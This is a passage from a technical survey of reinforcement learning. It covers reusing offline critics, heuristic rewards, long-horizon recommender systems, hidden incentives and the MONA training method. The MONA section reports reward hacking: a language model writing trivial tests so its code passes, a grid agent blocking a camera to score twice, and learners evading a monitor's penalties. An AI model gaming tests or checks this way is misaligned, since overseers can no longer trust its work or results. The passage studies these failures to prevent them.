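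The experiments cover 11 tasks in which a simulated robot walks through a maze, works in a kitchen, handles objects with a five-fingered hand, or picks up and places an object. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after online training. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible score during that training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard online method with no conservative term.

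| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC from scratch, with the recorded data | none | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL had the best final score in 9 of the 11 tasks. In one where the hand has to rotate a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99.

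The importance of calibration depends on the data. In one maze, Nakamoto and colleagues used recordings of a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values were far too low, and its performance dropped at the start of online training and never recovered. With varied recordings from a maze of the same size, CQL and Cal-QL did about equally well, because CQL's values were already above those of the mediocre recorded behaviour.

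In all these tests, the task stayed the same when online training began, so the old critic's long-range value estimates were still relevant. The tests didn't measure how well a calibrated critic adapts to new rewards.

### Training on without the old data

Cal-QL continues to train on the recorded data during the online phase. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested online training without that data. In a kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% and stayed there. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered, but hardly exceeded its earlier level.

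To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of old data in each training batch between 0% and 25%. The critic's TD error on new data was small in every case, but as the share fell, its error on old data grew and the values there diverged. The critic was no longer training on most of these states. With a neural network, we therefore can't calculate how long an old value will last by counting visits to its state, since training on other states can destroy it.

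Bootstrapping adds to the damage. The old critic assigns very low values to the unfamiliar state-action pairs the agent reaches in its first online steps, because offline training pushed those values down. The low values enter the targets and spread backward to states the agent has just visited, which Zhou and colleagues call a "downward spiral". By the time the values recover, the policy has already lost what it had learned.

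Warm Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL) begins with a warm-up, running the old policy for 5,000 steps without training it and storing those steps in an empty replay memory. It then trains the old policy and critic with SAC on new data alone. WSRL outperformed the other methods that didn't use old data on seven tasks, and it was as fast as or faster than methods that kept the old data. Without the warm-up, results in three environments were worse or varied much more.

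This seems to conflict with the poor result for CQL followed by SAC in the table, but the warm-up is only one of several differences between the two methods. WSRL also trains ten critics at once, applies layer normalization, makes four updates per step, and usually starts from a Cal-QL critic.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. The Cal-QL policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of WSRL, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a method that trains a new policy and critic but keeps the old data in its replay memory, had no successes after 50 minutes.

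The comparison with SERL doesn't separate the effect of the old critic from that of the old policy, but the simulations give some information about each. In the kitchen, starting from the old policy was crucial for fast learning. Starting from the old critic sped up learning in the mazes but added no benefit in some other tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the maze recordings covered more of the possible situations, which produced a better critic. So an old critic seems to help most when it was trained on broad data, while calibration matters most for critics trained on narrow data.

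In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues made a broader case for reusing the results of earlier training to give new agents a better start. According to Zhou and colleagues, this approach still requires keeping all the old data.

### Old critics for large robot policies

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) improved such models with a Cal-QL critic trained on demonstrations. As in WSRL, the robot first collects some experience with its current policy. FORCE then trains on this experience and the demonstrations before online training begins.

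Across six tasks on a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 48.3% before online training to 98.3% afterwards, and the average number of steps per task fell from 115 to 39. Without the warm-up, FORCE's performance in simulation dropped at the start of online training, and it took 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach an 80% success rate on a cube-stacking task. The study doesn't compare the old critic with a new one, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reuse.

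Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeQ*, tested the effect of earlier training on a critic. They trained one critic on about 40,000 recorded episodes of 131 tasks, then fine-tuned it for each new task. The robot's policy, which SeeQ doesn't train, proposes eight short action sequences, and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q-value. Over four two-armed tasks with 24 trials each, the average success rate rose from 35.4% to 66.7%.

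The table shows results for one of these tasks, hanging a T-shirt on a rod.

| Critic that selects the actions | Successes in 24 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| SeeQ without the earlier robot training | 8 |
| Smaller critic trained only on this task | 16 |
| SeeQ's earlier training, but TD learning of the whole task's value | 12 |
| SeeQ | 22 |

SeeQ avoids long chains of backups by estimating only the value of the current subtask, such as inserting the hanger into a sleeve. The network first names the subtask in words, then estimates the value of each proposed sequence for completing it. Its TD targets never include value from the next subtask. As Singh and colleagues point out, a robot packing one item may knock over another without lowering its score for the current subtask. The discount factor is 0.999, so at 60 steps per second the discount horizon is about 17 seconds, while the tasks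 last between one and three minutes. The fine-tuned critic represents value over thousands of steps at most and omits anything that affects only later subtasks.

*Guided Action Flow* (2026) also leaves the robot's policy unchanged and steers its actions with a critic. This critic is small and was trained on recorded attempts at the tasks. The success rate across six tasks rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

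Other recent methods begin online training with a new critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains only a policy offline, by imitation, then briefly trains a new critic on the recorded data just before online training. *RL Token* (2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, trains a small policy and critic online on features from a vision-language-action model. These features carry over what that model learned about images and movements, but the critic learns its values during online practice.

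### Keeping the old critic in the reward

In all the methods that continue to train an old critic, its errors can in principle disappear. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a fixed value function h, which they call a heuristic, inside the reward. It may come from earlier data or from a person's knowledge of the task. A mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1 changes both the reward and the discount factor:

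new reward = r + (1−λ)γh(s′), new discount factor = λγ

The learner's one-step target is then

r + (1−λ)γh(s′) + λγV(s′)

where V is its own estimate. This has the same form as the equation that links one lambda-return to the next. The learner's values therefore settle at the expected lambda-return, with h supplying all the value estimates. In an ordinary lambda-return, those estimates improve during training, but here they stay fixed.

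At λ = 0, the discount factor is 0 and the reward is r + γh(s′). This setting gives the earlier myopic learner that had an outside estimate in its reward and chose B in the two-action task. With γ = 0.9 and an exact h, B is worth 7.29 at every λ.

In this task, an inexact h can make the learner wrongly reject B or wrongly choose it. If h is 0 everywhere, B's value is 10(0.9λ)³, and the learner chooses B only if λ is above about 0.52. If h is out of date and the late reward has dropped to 0, B's value is 7.29(1−λ³), and the learner keeps choosing B for any λ below about 0.95, however long it trains.

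Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss from following a policy in the original task is the sum of two parts, a bias from the change of task and a regret from solving the new task imperfectly. A smaller λ makes the new task easier but can increase the bias. If h is within ε of the optimal values, the bias is at most

(1−λγ)²/(1−γ)² × ε

At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ε by 10,000 for λ = 0 and by about 35 for λ = 0.95. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 100, and at λ = 0 the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01. Actual losses may be far smaller than the bound.

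Adding the same number to h in every state changes neither part of the loss, because both depend only on differences in h between states. A critic that is 5 too low everywhere is therefore harmless here, while in online fine-tuning with CQL such an error can make a worse action look better. Cheng and colleagues show that some pessimistic offline methods produce especially suitable heuristics, meaning that in every state, some action's reward plus the discounted h of the next state is at least as high as h. This removes one of the two sources of bias in their analysis.

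A poor policy can still provide a good heuristic. In a small corridor, the agent can take a small reward nearby or go through a penalty to reach better rewards further on. At λ = 0.5, the learner found the best policy when it used the values of a random policy as its heuristic, but not when it used those of a myopic policy. The random policy earned less than the myopic one from the starting state, but its values rose in the same direction as the optimal values.

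The main experiments used simulated robots. In four tasks with frequent rewards, Cheng and colleagues trained h on the observed returns of earlier policies and added it to SAC, after starting with imitation. They repeated each experiment 30 times. Learning was generally faster, but the gain was small in one task, and in another the method may have settled on a worse solution. Setting h to 0 with the same λ schedule brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the information in h, not just from a lower discount factor. Potential-based shaping with the same h made SAC perform worse than it did without shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the changed scale of the rewards and to the discount factor, which stays high.

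### Searching a few steps ahead of an expert's values

A learner can also use several observed rewards before relying on the fixed values. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) train a policy to maximize the sum of its rewards over the next k steps and the value an expert's critic gives to the state it then reaches. Their method differs from the heuristic method in the same way that an n-step return differs from a lambda-return.

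When the agent looks only one step ahead (k = 1), small errors in the critic can greatly increase its total cost. Sun and colleagues prove this with a task that has two rows of states. Each step in the upper row has a cost of 0, and each step in the lower row has a cost of 1. The agent can move to either row at every step, so the true future cost is 0 from an upper state and 1 from a lower one. Suppose the critic estimates slightly more than 0.5 for upper states and slightly less than 0.5 for lower ones. These estimates are off by only about 0.5, but they make the agent always move to the lower row. At γ = 0.99, its total discounted cost is 99 instead of 0. With k = 2, the agent's lookahead includes the first cost in the lower row, so it stays in the upper row.

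If the critic's error is ε, the upper bound on the loss is proportional to γᵏ/(1−γᵏ) × ε. At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε falls from 99 for k = 1 to 9.5 for k = 10 and 1.5 for k = 50. But a larger k gives the learner a harder problem and noisier data, so the best k depends on how accurate the critic is.

Sun and colleagues trained a critic by TD learning on an expert's recorded episodes and then discarded the expert. In tasks with continuous movements, k had to be around 20% to 30% of the episode length for good results, and k = 1 learned very little. The recordings probably covered only a small part of the possible states, so the critic was unreliable elsewhere. Even with k equal to the full episode length, a learner shaped with the expert's values did better than the same kind of learner without them. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with SAC, so whether shaping alone helps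 seems to depend on the algorithm.

### When the old values are wrong

The two-action task shows which ways of using an old critic let a learner correct it. In the table, the old critic was exact when the late reward was 10. The step size is 0.1, and γ = 0.9 unless the row gives another value.

| Use of the old critic | Final choice, late reward still 10 | Final choice, late reward now 0 |
|---|---|---|
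| Initial Q-values | B | A, after 61 tries of B |
| Initial Q-values, with γ = 0 | A, after 19 tries of B | A, after 19 tries of B |
| Inside the reward, λ = 0 | B | B |
| Inside the reward, λ = 0.9 | B | B |
| Inside the reward, λ = 0.98 | B | A |
| After a window of 3 rewards | B | B |
| After a window of 4 rewards | B | A |

If the critic only initializes the learner's values, the learner's own rewards and discount factor determine its final choice. Ordinary training removes wrong initial values, but at γ = 0 it also removes correct ones. A critic used in the training target keeps influencing the learner at any discount factor, whether its values are right or out of date, unless someone changes the critic, λ or the window. If a critic selects the actions of a fixed policy, as in SeeQ, its errors also remain until someone retrains the critic.

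Cheng and colleagues designed their method to raise λ toward 1 during training. At λ = 1 the heuristic disappears from the target and remains in the learner's estimates only as an ordinary initial value, which further training can erase. But on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98. The heuristic and any errors in it therefore stayed in the reward for all of training.

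## YouTube's recommender: greedy ranking on a long-term score

A recommender that shows the videos with the highest scores does no planning when it chooses, but it can still act on long-range value if the scores include it. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) reports a test of this on YouTube that replaced one of the predictions used in the ranking. The production system predicted how much a user would engage with a video right away. The test system instead used a critic's estimate of the user's engagement from that video onward, including later visits.

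YouTube had on the order of a billion users and 100 million videos at the time. For each visit to the homepage, one program picked hundreds of candidate videos, and a neural network called the ranker scored them. The ranker combined several predictions, such as the chance of a click, and Ie and colleagues changed only the engagement prediction. The test network had the same hidden layers and input features as the production network, so any difference in horizon had to come from training.

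### Valuing a page of videos

The homepage shows several videos at once, called a slate. Choosing just 3 videos from 100 candidates allows 161,700 different slates, far too many to learn a separate value for each. SlateQ, the method of Ie and colleagues, avoids this with two assumptions:

- The user picks at most one video from a slate. If the user returns to the page for a second video, that counts as a new choice in a new state.
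- The reward and the user's next state depend only on the video the user picked, not on the others in the slate.

Let q(s, i) be the expected return once a user in state s has picked video i. The value of a slate A is then

Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) q(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks video i from the slate, and the sum includes the option of picking nothing. The critic only has to learn values for single videos. The second assumption is an approximation, since a thumbnail that the user doesn't click may still make them curious about a topic.

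The choice probabilities come from a model of clicks, which most recommenders already have. In the simplest version, each video has a weight v, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose a slate contains a short clip and a documentary:

| Video | Weight v | Immediate minutes | Long-term minutes | v × immediate | v × long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
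| Documentary | 1 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

If picking nothing has a weight of 1 and a value of 0, the slate's long-term value is (2 × 5 + 1 × 12)/4 = 5.5 minutes. A ranker that uses immediate minutes puts the clip first, and one that uses long-term minutes puts the documentary first. Both serve recommendations greedily, sorting items by weight times estimated minutes without planning later recommendations. They differ only in how the estimate of minutes is trained.

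Sorting this way doesn't always produce the best slate, because each added video takes clicks away from the others. Ie and colleagues show that a linear program can find the best slate exactly, but they used sorting in the live system because it is fast.

### How the long-term score was trained

The critic learned from pairs of consecutive homepage visits. For a video i that the user clicked, the update was

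q(s, i) ← q(s, i) + α[r + γ Σⱼ P(j | s′, A′) q(s′, j) − q(s, i)]

where r is the immediate engagement, s′ is the user's state at the next visit and A′ is the slate that the system showed then. This is the one-step TD update with the value of the next slate written out. It contains no maximum over slates, so the critic learns the value of the policy that produced the data. This form of update is called SARSA, after the state, action, reward, next state and next action that it uses.

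The next values came from a label network, which played the same role as DQN's target network. Its weights started at zero, so the first targets contained only immediate engagement, and the critic initially matched the myopic predictor. As in DQN, each later copy of the critic's weights into the label network extended the estimates by about one step, which here was one visit.

Homepage visits can be minutes or weeks apart, so Ie and colleagues discounted by time instead of by step. A reward at time t₂ has the weight γ^((t₂−t₁)/c) at an earlier visit t₁, where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, a reward a week later would count for 48% of its value. They also capped each user's trajectory at a fixed number of days. The paper doesn't give γ, c or the number of days, so we can't calculate the discount horizon of the live system.

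### The live test and the simulations

For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users received recommendations from the new system, while a control group stayed with the production system. Engagement time per session was consistently and statistically significantly higher with the new system, though the paper shows the size of the increase only in a graph. Much of the extra engagement came from videos near the top of the slate. Ranking has the most influence there because the first three positions account for about 95% of engagement.

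This is good evidence that a bootstrapped score can beat a heavily tuned myopic one in a real product. It doesn't establish the score's effective horizon. It also doesn't show whether users were better off, because engagement was both the training signal and the measure of success.

The simulations help explain where this kind of gain comes from. Each simulated user starts with 200 units of time, and each video uses 4 units, minus a bonus that grows with the video's quality. Users choose videos by topic and can't see the quality in advance. A recommender that steers them toward high-quality topics therefore gets longer sessions, but it may lose some clicks first. The table shows the average return per user and the average video quality, where 0 is the middle of the quality scale.

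| Training | How the slate is built | Return | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic, γ = 0 | sorting | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SARSA, γ = 1 | sorting | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| Myopic, γ = 0 | one video at a time | 166.3 | −0.55 |
| SARSA, γ = 1 | one video at a time | 172.1 | −0.39 |
| Q-learning, γ = 1 | exact best slate | 174.6 | −0.31 |

Building the slate one video at a time takes into account the videos already chosen. This didn't help the myopic score, but it almost tripled the long-term score's advantage. The live test used plain sorting, so much of the long-range value in the critic never reached the user.

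In a separate simulation, a Q-learner that treated each slate as a single action earned a return of 164.2, compared with 170.7 for SlateQ with SARSA, and took about six times as long to train. SlateQ also still outperformed the myopic system when the simulated users chose by reading down the list, even though it had trained with a different choice model.

### When retraining amounts to planning

The SARSA critic evaluates the current policy, so sorting by its scores improves on that policy by one step. But a deployed recommender keeps collecting data and retraining, which Ie and colleagues point out is a form of policy iteration. This classical method alternates between evaluation, which estimates Q for the current policy, and improvement, which switches to the action with the highest Q in every state. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the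 old one from every state, and in a finite task, repeating the two steps leads to the best policy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, apply this argument to recommenders that use no TD learning. Suppose a company trains an ordinary predictor of a long-term metric, such as watch time in the rest of a session, and always recommends the video with the highest prediction. The predictor estimates Q for the policy that produced its data, so retraining it is policy evaluation and ranking by it is policy improvement. Engineers may still call the system myopic because it treats each recommendation as a separate prediction problem. Carroll and colleagues write that they had not found the argument in print, though some practitioners already knew it.

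For example, a session might have two screens. On the first, the system can recommend a clip or the first episode of a series. The user watches the clip for 5 minutes and leaves, or watches the episode for 1 minute and goes on to the second screen. There the system can recommend another clip, which the user watches for 2 minutes before leaving, or the second episode, which the user watches for 1 minute before always watching a third for 10 minutes. The system starts with the policy that maximizes immediate watch time, which recommends the clip on both screens, but in 10% of cases it shows the other video instead.

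In the first round, the company trains the predictor on sessions from this policy. On the second screen, the clip leads to 2 minutes in total and the second episode to 11. On the first screen, the clip leads to 5 minutes. The first episode leads to 1 minute plus the minutes from the second screen, where the policy recommends the clip 90% of the time, so its average is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 11 = 3.9 minutes. The new policy therefore switches to the series on the second screen but still recommends the clip on the first.

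In the second round, the predictor trains on sessions from the new policy. The first episode now usually leads to the second, so its average rises to 1 + 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 2 = 11.1, and the system changes its recommendation on the first screen too.

| Policy | First screen | Second screen | Average minutes per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | clip | clip | 4.9 |
| After one round | clip | series | 5.6 |
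| After two rounds | series | series | 10.5 |

Every label in this example is a watch time that the company observed, as in Monte Carlo learning, so no target contains a value estimate. The two rounds of deployment let the system learn that the first episode is valuable if the later recommendation changes too. Q-learning would learn this through the maximum in its target.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is the longest horizon in the metrics it predicts, which in the example is the session. If the series also brought the user back the next day, the system would not take that into account, however much it was retrained.

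### What weakens the argument

The convergence result requires the predictor's error to be sufficiently low, including for videos that the current policy rarely shows. If the original policy in the example never showed the first episode, the data would contain nothing about it. A predictor could generalize from similar videos, but if it wrongly guessed below 5 minutes, the policy would never show the episode and no data would correct the guess. The description of the user must also contain whatever affects later behaviour, and users must behave the same way in every round. But real users' tastes and the supply of videos change all the time.

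Old data slow the process down. If the predictor in the example averaged both rounds equally, it would estimate 7.5 minutes for the first episode instead of 11.1. That is still high enough to cause the switch, but it would be too low if the first clip were worth 8 minutes.

Real systems also filter the candidates and often reorder them to add variety, so they don't always show the video with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues mention this, along with prediction errors and changing conditions, and say nobody has yet studied how much these factors limit the effect in practice.

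Metrics that cover a moving window, such as activity over the next 60 days, raise a further problem. Each recommendation has its own window, which ends a day later than the window for a recommendation made the day before. Successive choices therefore don't maximize a single return, and the usual improvement guarantee doesn't apply directly. The argument is best read as showing what repeated retraining pushes toward, not where a particular recommender will end up.

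### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify uses long-term predictions to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes the system as one policy improvement step on a single part of the existing recommender. The system is based on the observation that people often don't keep listening to the shows they are most likely to try.

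The score combines three parts. An existing model predicts the user's short-term response to the recommendation. The system then works out how each possible response would change the user's listening history with that show. Finally, a "stickiness" model predicts how strong the user's long-term listening habit with the show would be after that change. In one A/B test, using this score raised the average listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among affected users. Overall app use also improved significantly in a larger test.

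The habit forecast serves as a value function, but a much narrower one than usual. It covers only future listening to the recommended show, so it leaves out effects on other shows and on subscription cancellations. Maystre and colleagues restricted it this way because the effect of one recommendation on months of total listening is tiny compared with the normal variation between users. They compare the problem to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. In their illustrative experiments, the restricted model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic one.

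The value of a first recommendation also depends on later ones, as in the session with two screens. A show may be worth recommending today only if the system is likely to recommend it again when a new episode comes out. The estimates depend on the rest of the recommender staying the same, so they would need retraining after a major change.

Maystre and colleagues contrast their 60-day horizon with earlier work that had much shorter horizons. Two of the systems they cite used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation, or horizons of about 2 and 10 recommendations. They also describe SlateQ as optimizing a single viewing session. That fits its simulations, but in the live test SlateQ was trained on successive homepage visits, which could be days apart. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) also describes Spotify's approach, as an example of how assumptions about the value function can make long-term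 optimization practical.

Other recommender designs put the long-term estimate in different places. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps an existing policy that selects items by auction, learns that policy's Q-values, and shifts its choices toward items with higher Q-values. As at Spotify, the aim is one step of improvement rather than the best possible policy. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) runs reinforcement learning within single sessions and adds a bonus at the end of each session, based on a separate estimate of long-term behaviour, such as the number of sessions per month.

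### What a longer horizon makes worthwhile

A recommender with a longer horizon can also get more reward by changing what its users like. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them after seeing one. The first conspiracy theory recommended to him has a reward of −100, and each later one has a reward of 100. A system that counts only the next recommendation's reward would avoid conspiracy theories, but one that adds up rewards over three or more recommendations would gain by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

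Clickbait raises engagement now but lowers it later by eroding the user's trust, so a myopic system recommends it, and a longer horizon can prevent this. According to Carroll and colleagues, reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to include the engagement lost to clickbait might also include the engagement gained from addictive habits.

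Some researchers therefore want to keep certain learners myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that setting γ to 0 is not always enough. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would raise a learner's performance but the learner would not learn to do so even with unlimited training. Designers may rely on an incentive staying hidden without realizing it, and a change to the training procedure can then lead the learner to act on it.

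### A myopic learner that invests in its future

Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, without observing what it did before. The table shows the agent's reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −0.5. Cooperation is worthwhile for any discount factor γ above 0.5, but a learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and Krueger and colleagues count frequent cooperation as a failure.

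An ordinary policy learner with γ = 0 passed the test, but it often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

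One explanation is that this outer loop works on a longer time scale than the learners inside it. If it compares learners after ten steps, those that cooperated have a higher reward. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer learner that adjusted the policy to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was above 1. The outer learner in effect had a longer reward window, although the inner learner still had γ = 0.

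Population-based training also failed at T = 1, when it compared only single rewards, probably because a learner's current action indicates its previous one. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the method copies it. The copy takes the place of a learner that had just cooperated, so it also earns 0.5 at first, while the original defector falls to −0.5. On the next step both defectors earn −0.5, less than the cooperators, so copies of cooperators start to replace them before defection can take over.

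Q-learning with γ = 0 can fail for a similar reason without any outer loop. If the previous action were equally often cooperation or defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner that rarely switches actions mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. Its average reward is therefore close to 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, even though defecting earns 0.5 more after either previous action.

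To produce this failure, Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its first state to "cooperated". In 10 of 30 runs, it then cooperated most of the time, with both Q-values near −0.07, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs. Without these conditions, the learner always ended up defecting. If the state included the learner's previous action, it would keep separate estimates for the two rows of the table and learn that defection is better in both. The failure therefore comes from information missing from the state, as in Sutton's example of the board position.

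None of these failures involve bootstrapping, so removing the critic or multiplying its output by zero would not have prevented them. Population-based training selects on observed rewards, the outer learner adds up observed rewards, and the Q-learner's target at γ = 0 is a single observed reward.

### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. Each learner's reward no longer depends on its own previous action, so neither the longer time scale nor the correlation can favour cooperation, as long as no learner returns to the same copy within one interval of the outer loop.

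In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping prevented all the Q-learner's failures and reduced cooperation under population-based training to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The exception was a population of only 10 learners with a very short interval (T = 1), where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which a network learned by ordinary supervised training to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that type of article, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The researchers trained 20 such networks with and without population-based training, which selected networks by how accurately they predicted clicks. Selection made the networks more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the audience narrowed sooner to a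 single type of user. Among networks with an accuracy above 60%, those trained with selection changed their users more than equally accurate networks trained without it.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The copies of the environment started with the same users but drifted apart, so each swap gave a network users whom other networks had shaped, and who might need different predictions. This problem would be harder for YouTube or Spotify, which each have only one population of users and can't copy it.

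## MONA: a value function used as a one-step reward

A learner with γ = 0 can't handle a long task unless its immediate reward already reflects later consequences. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, supplies this information by adding an approval to each action's immediate reward. The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. This is how the learner with γ = 0 came to choose B in the two-action task, where someone had added an estimate of 7.29 to its reward. Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning has the same form at λ = 0, but it aims to speed up learning, whereas MONA aims to keep a learner from discovering long, high-reward plans that nobody understands.

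### Why the forecast comes from an overseer

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish hacks that need one action from hacks that need several. A chatbot hacks its reward in a single step when it tells users what they want to hear. In a multi-step hack, an early action earns little by itself but makes a high reward possible later. These hacks are harder to catch because the early steps can look harmless and can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

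In one MONA experiment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on how much they cover, and the reward for the code depends on the share of tests it passes. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. It earned less measured reward but did much better on a separate set of good tests.

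Ordinary reinforcement learning produces this hack because it carries the reward for passing the tests back to the step in which the model wrote them. A designer who notices the problem can change the reward, but that only works for hacks that someone notices. Penalizing whatever a monitor detects can even make things worse, since the learner may find a version of the hack that the monitor misses. MONA instead stops the later reward from reaching the earlier step. In state s, an ordinary learner looks for the action a with the highest

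r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

A MONA learner looks for the action with the highest

r(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴬ is the approval. The approval can come from a person, a written rule or another model, but it must not depend on observing what the action led to. Under this condition, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an action can gain nothing in training by influencing later states or rewards. It can still gain by looking better to the overseer than it is, so single-step hacks remain possible. In the programming task, for example, the code can list the expected answer to each test one by one. A penalty for long code discouraged this.

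In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, a co-author of *MONA*, why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests, since trivial tests are also correct. Lindner answered that the language model scoring the tests probably gave somewhat higher marks to more varied ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't try a score that measured only correctness. MONA removed the incentive to prefer trivial tests, but the incentive to write good ones had to come from something else.

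### Camera Dropbox

Language models are too expensive for experiments with many horizons, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and is meant to push one of them into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode doesn't end when a box falls in, so the agent can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

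Suppose the intended solution takes 5 moves and the hack takes 15. Without discounting, the returns are 0.95 and 1.85, so a long-horizon learner should block the camera.

To build the approval, the researchers wrote down the reward they wanted, which is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They found the best policy for this reward by value iteration, which repeats one-step backups over all states, and used that policy's value function as the approval. A state k moves from scoring has value 1 − 0.01k. An agent five moves from scoring gets −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95 for a move along the intended route. A move toward the camera that leaves it six moves away gets −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. The one-step learner takes the intended route because its training signal includes no reward for a second box it could score later.

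MONA removes the agent's incentive to set up a hack, but not the reward for the hack's last step. If the camera were already blocked and the second box stood next to the hole, pushing the box in would still give an immediate reward of 0.99, and the agent would probably do it.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimization horizon M, the number of steps over which the agent maximizes its reward, from 1 to the whole episode. With exact approval, the agent didn't learn the hack at M = 1, and hacking became more common as M increased. They also added random noise to the approval to imitate a less accurate overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well as the noise increased, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

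The small differences in approval help explain this. The two moves above differ by only 0.02, so if each state's approval has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse move looks better about 44% of the time. A longer horizon includes the reward of 1 itself, which errors of this size rarely outweigh. But a horizon long enough to include two such rewards also includes the hack.

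Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. In another version, blocking the camera took up to three translucent boxes, and the more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could safely be. A designer normally doesn't know how long the shortest hack is. Lindner told Filan that he would choose the longest step within which the system can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't undo.

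A shorter horizon doesn't always hurt performance or improve safety. Farquhar and colleagues give a small task in which a one-step learner earns 91 and a two-step learner earns −91, because the path that looks better after two steps turns out badly on the third. Similarly, a short-sighted learner can take the first step of a hack if that step happens to bring a high reward.

The approval in Camera Dropbox comes from someone who already knows the right reward. The experiment is good evidence that a short horizon blocks this hack, but it doesn't test whether a realistic overseer could give such approval.

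### How training data become one-step episodes

With a table of values, making the learner myopic is easy. The program sets all values to 0, performs M backups and acts on the result, much like the fixed-horizon learners of De Asis and colleagues. For a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues keep a standard training algorithm such as PPO and change the data it trains on. The agent plays a normal episode, then the program cuts the recording into one-step sub-episodes and adds the approval to each step's reward.

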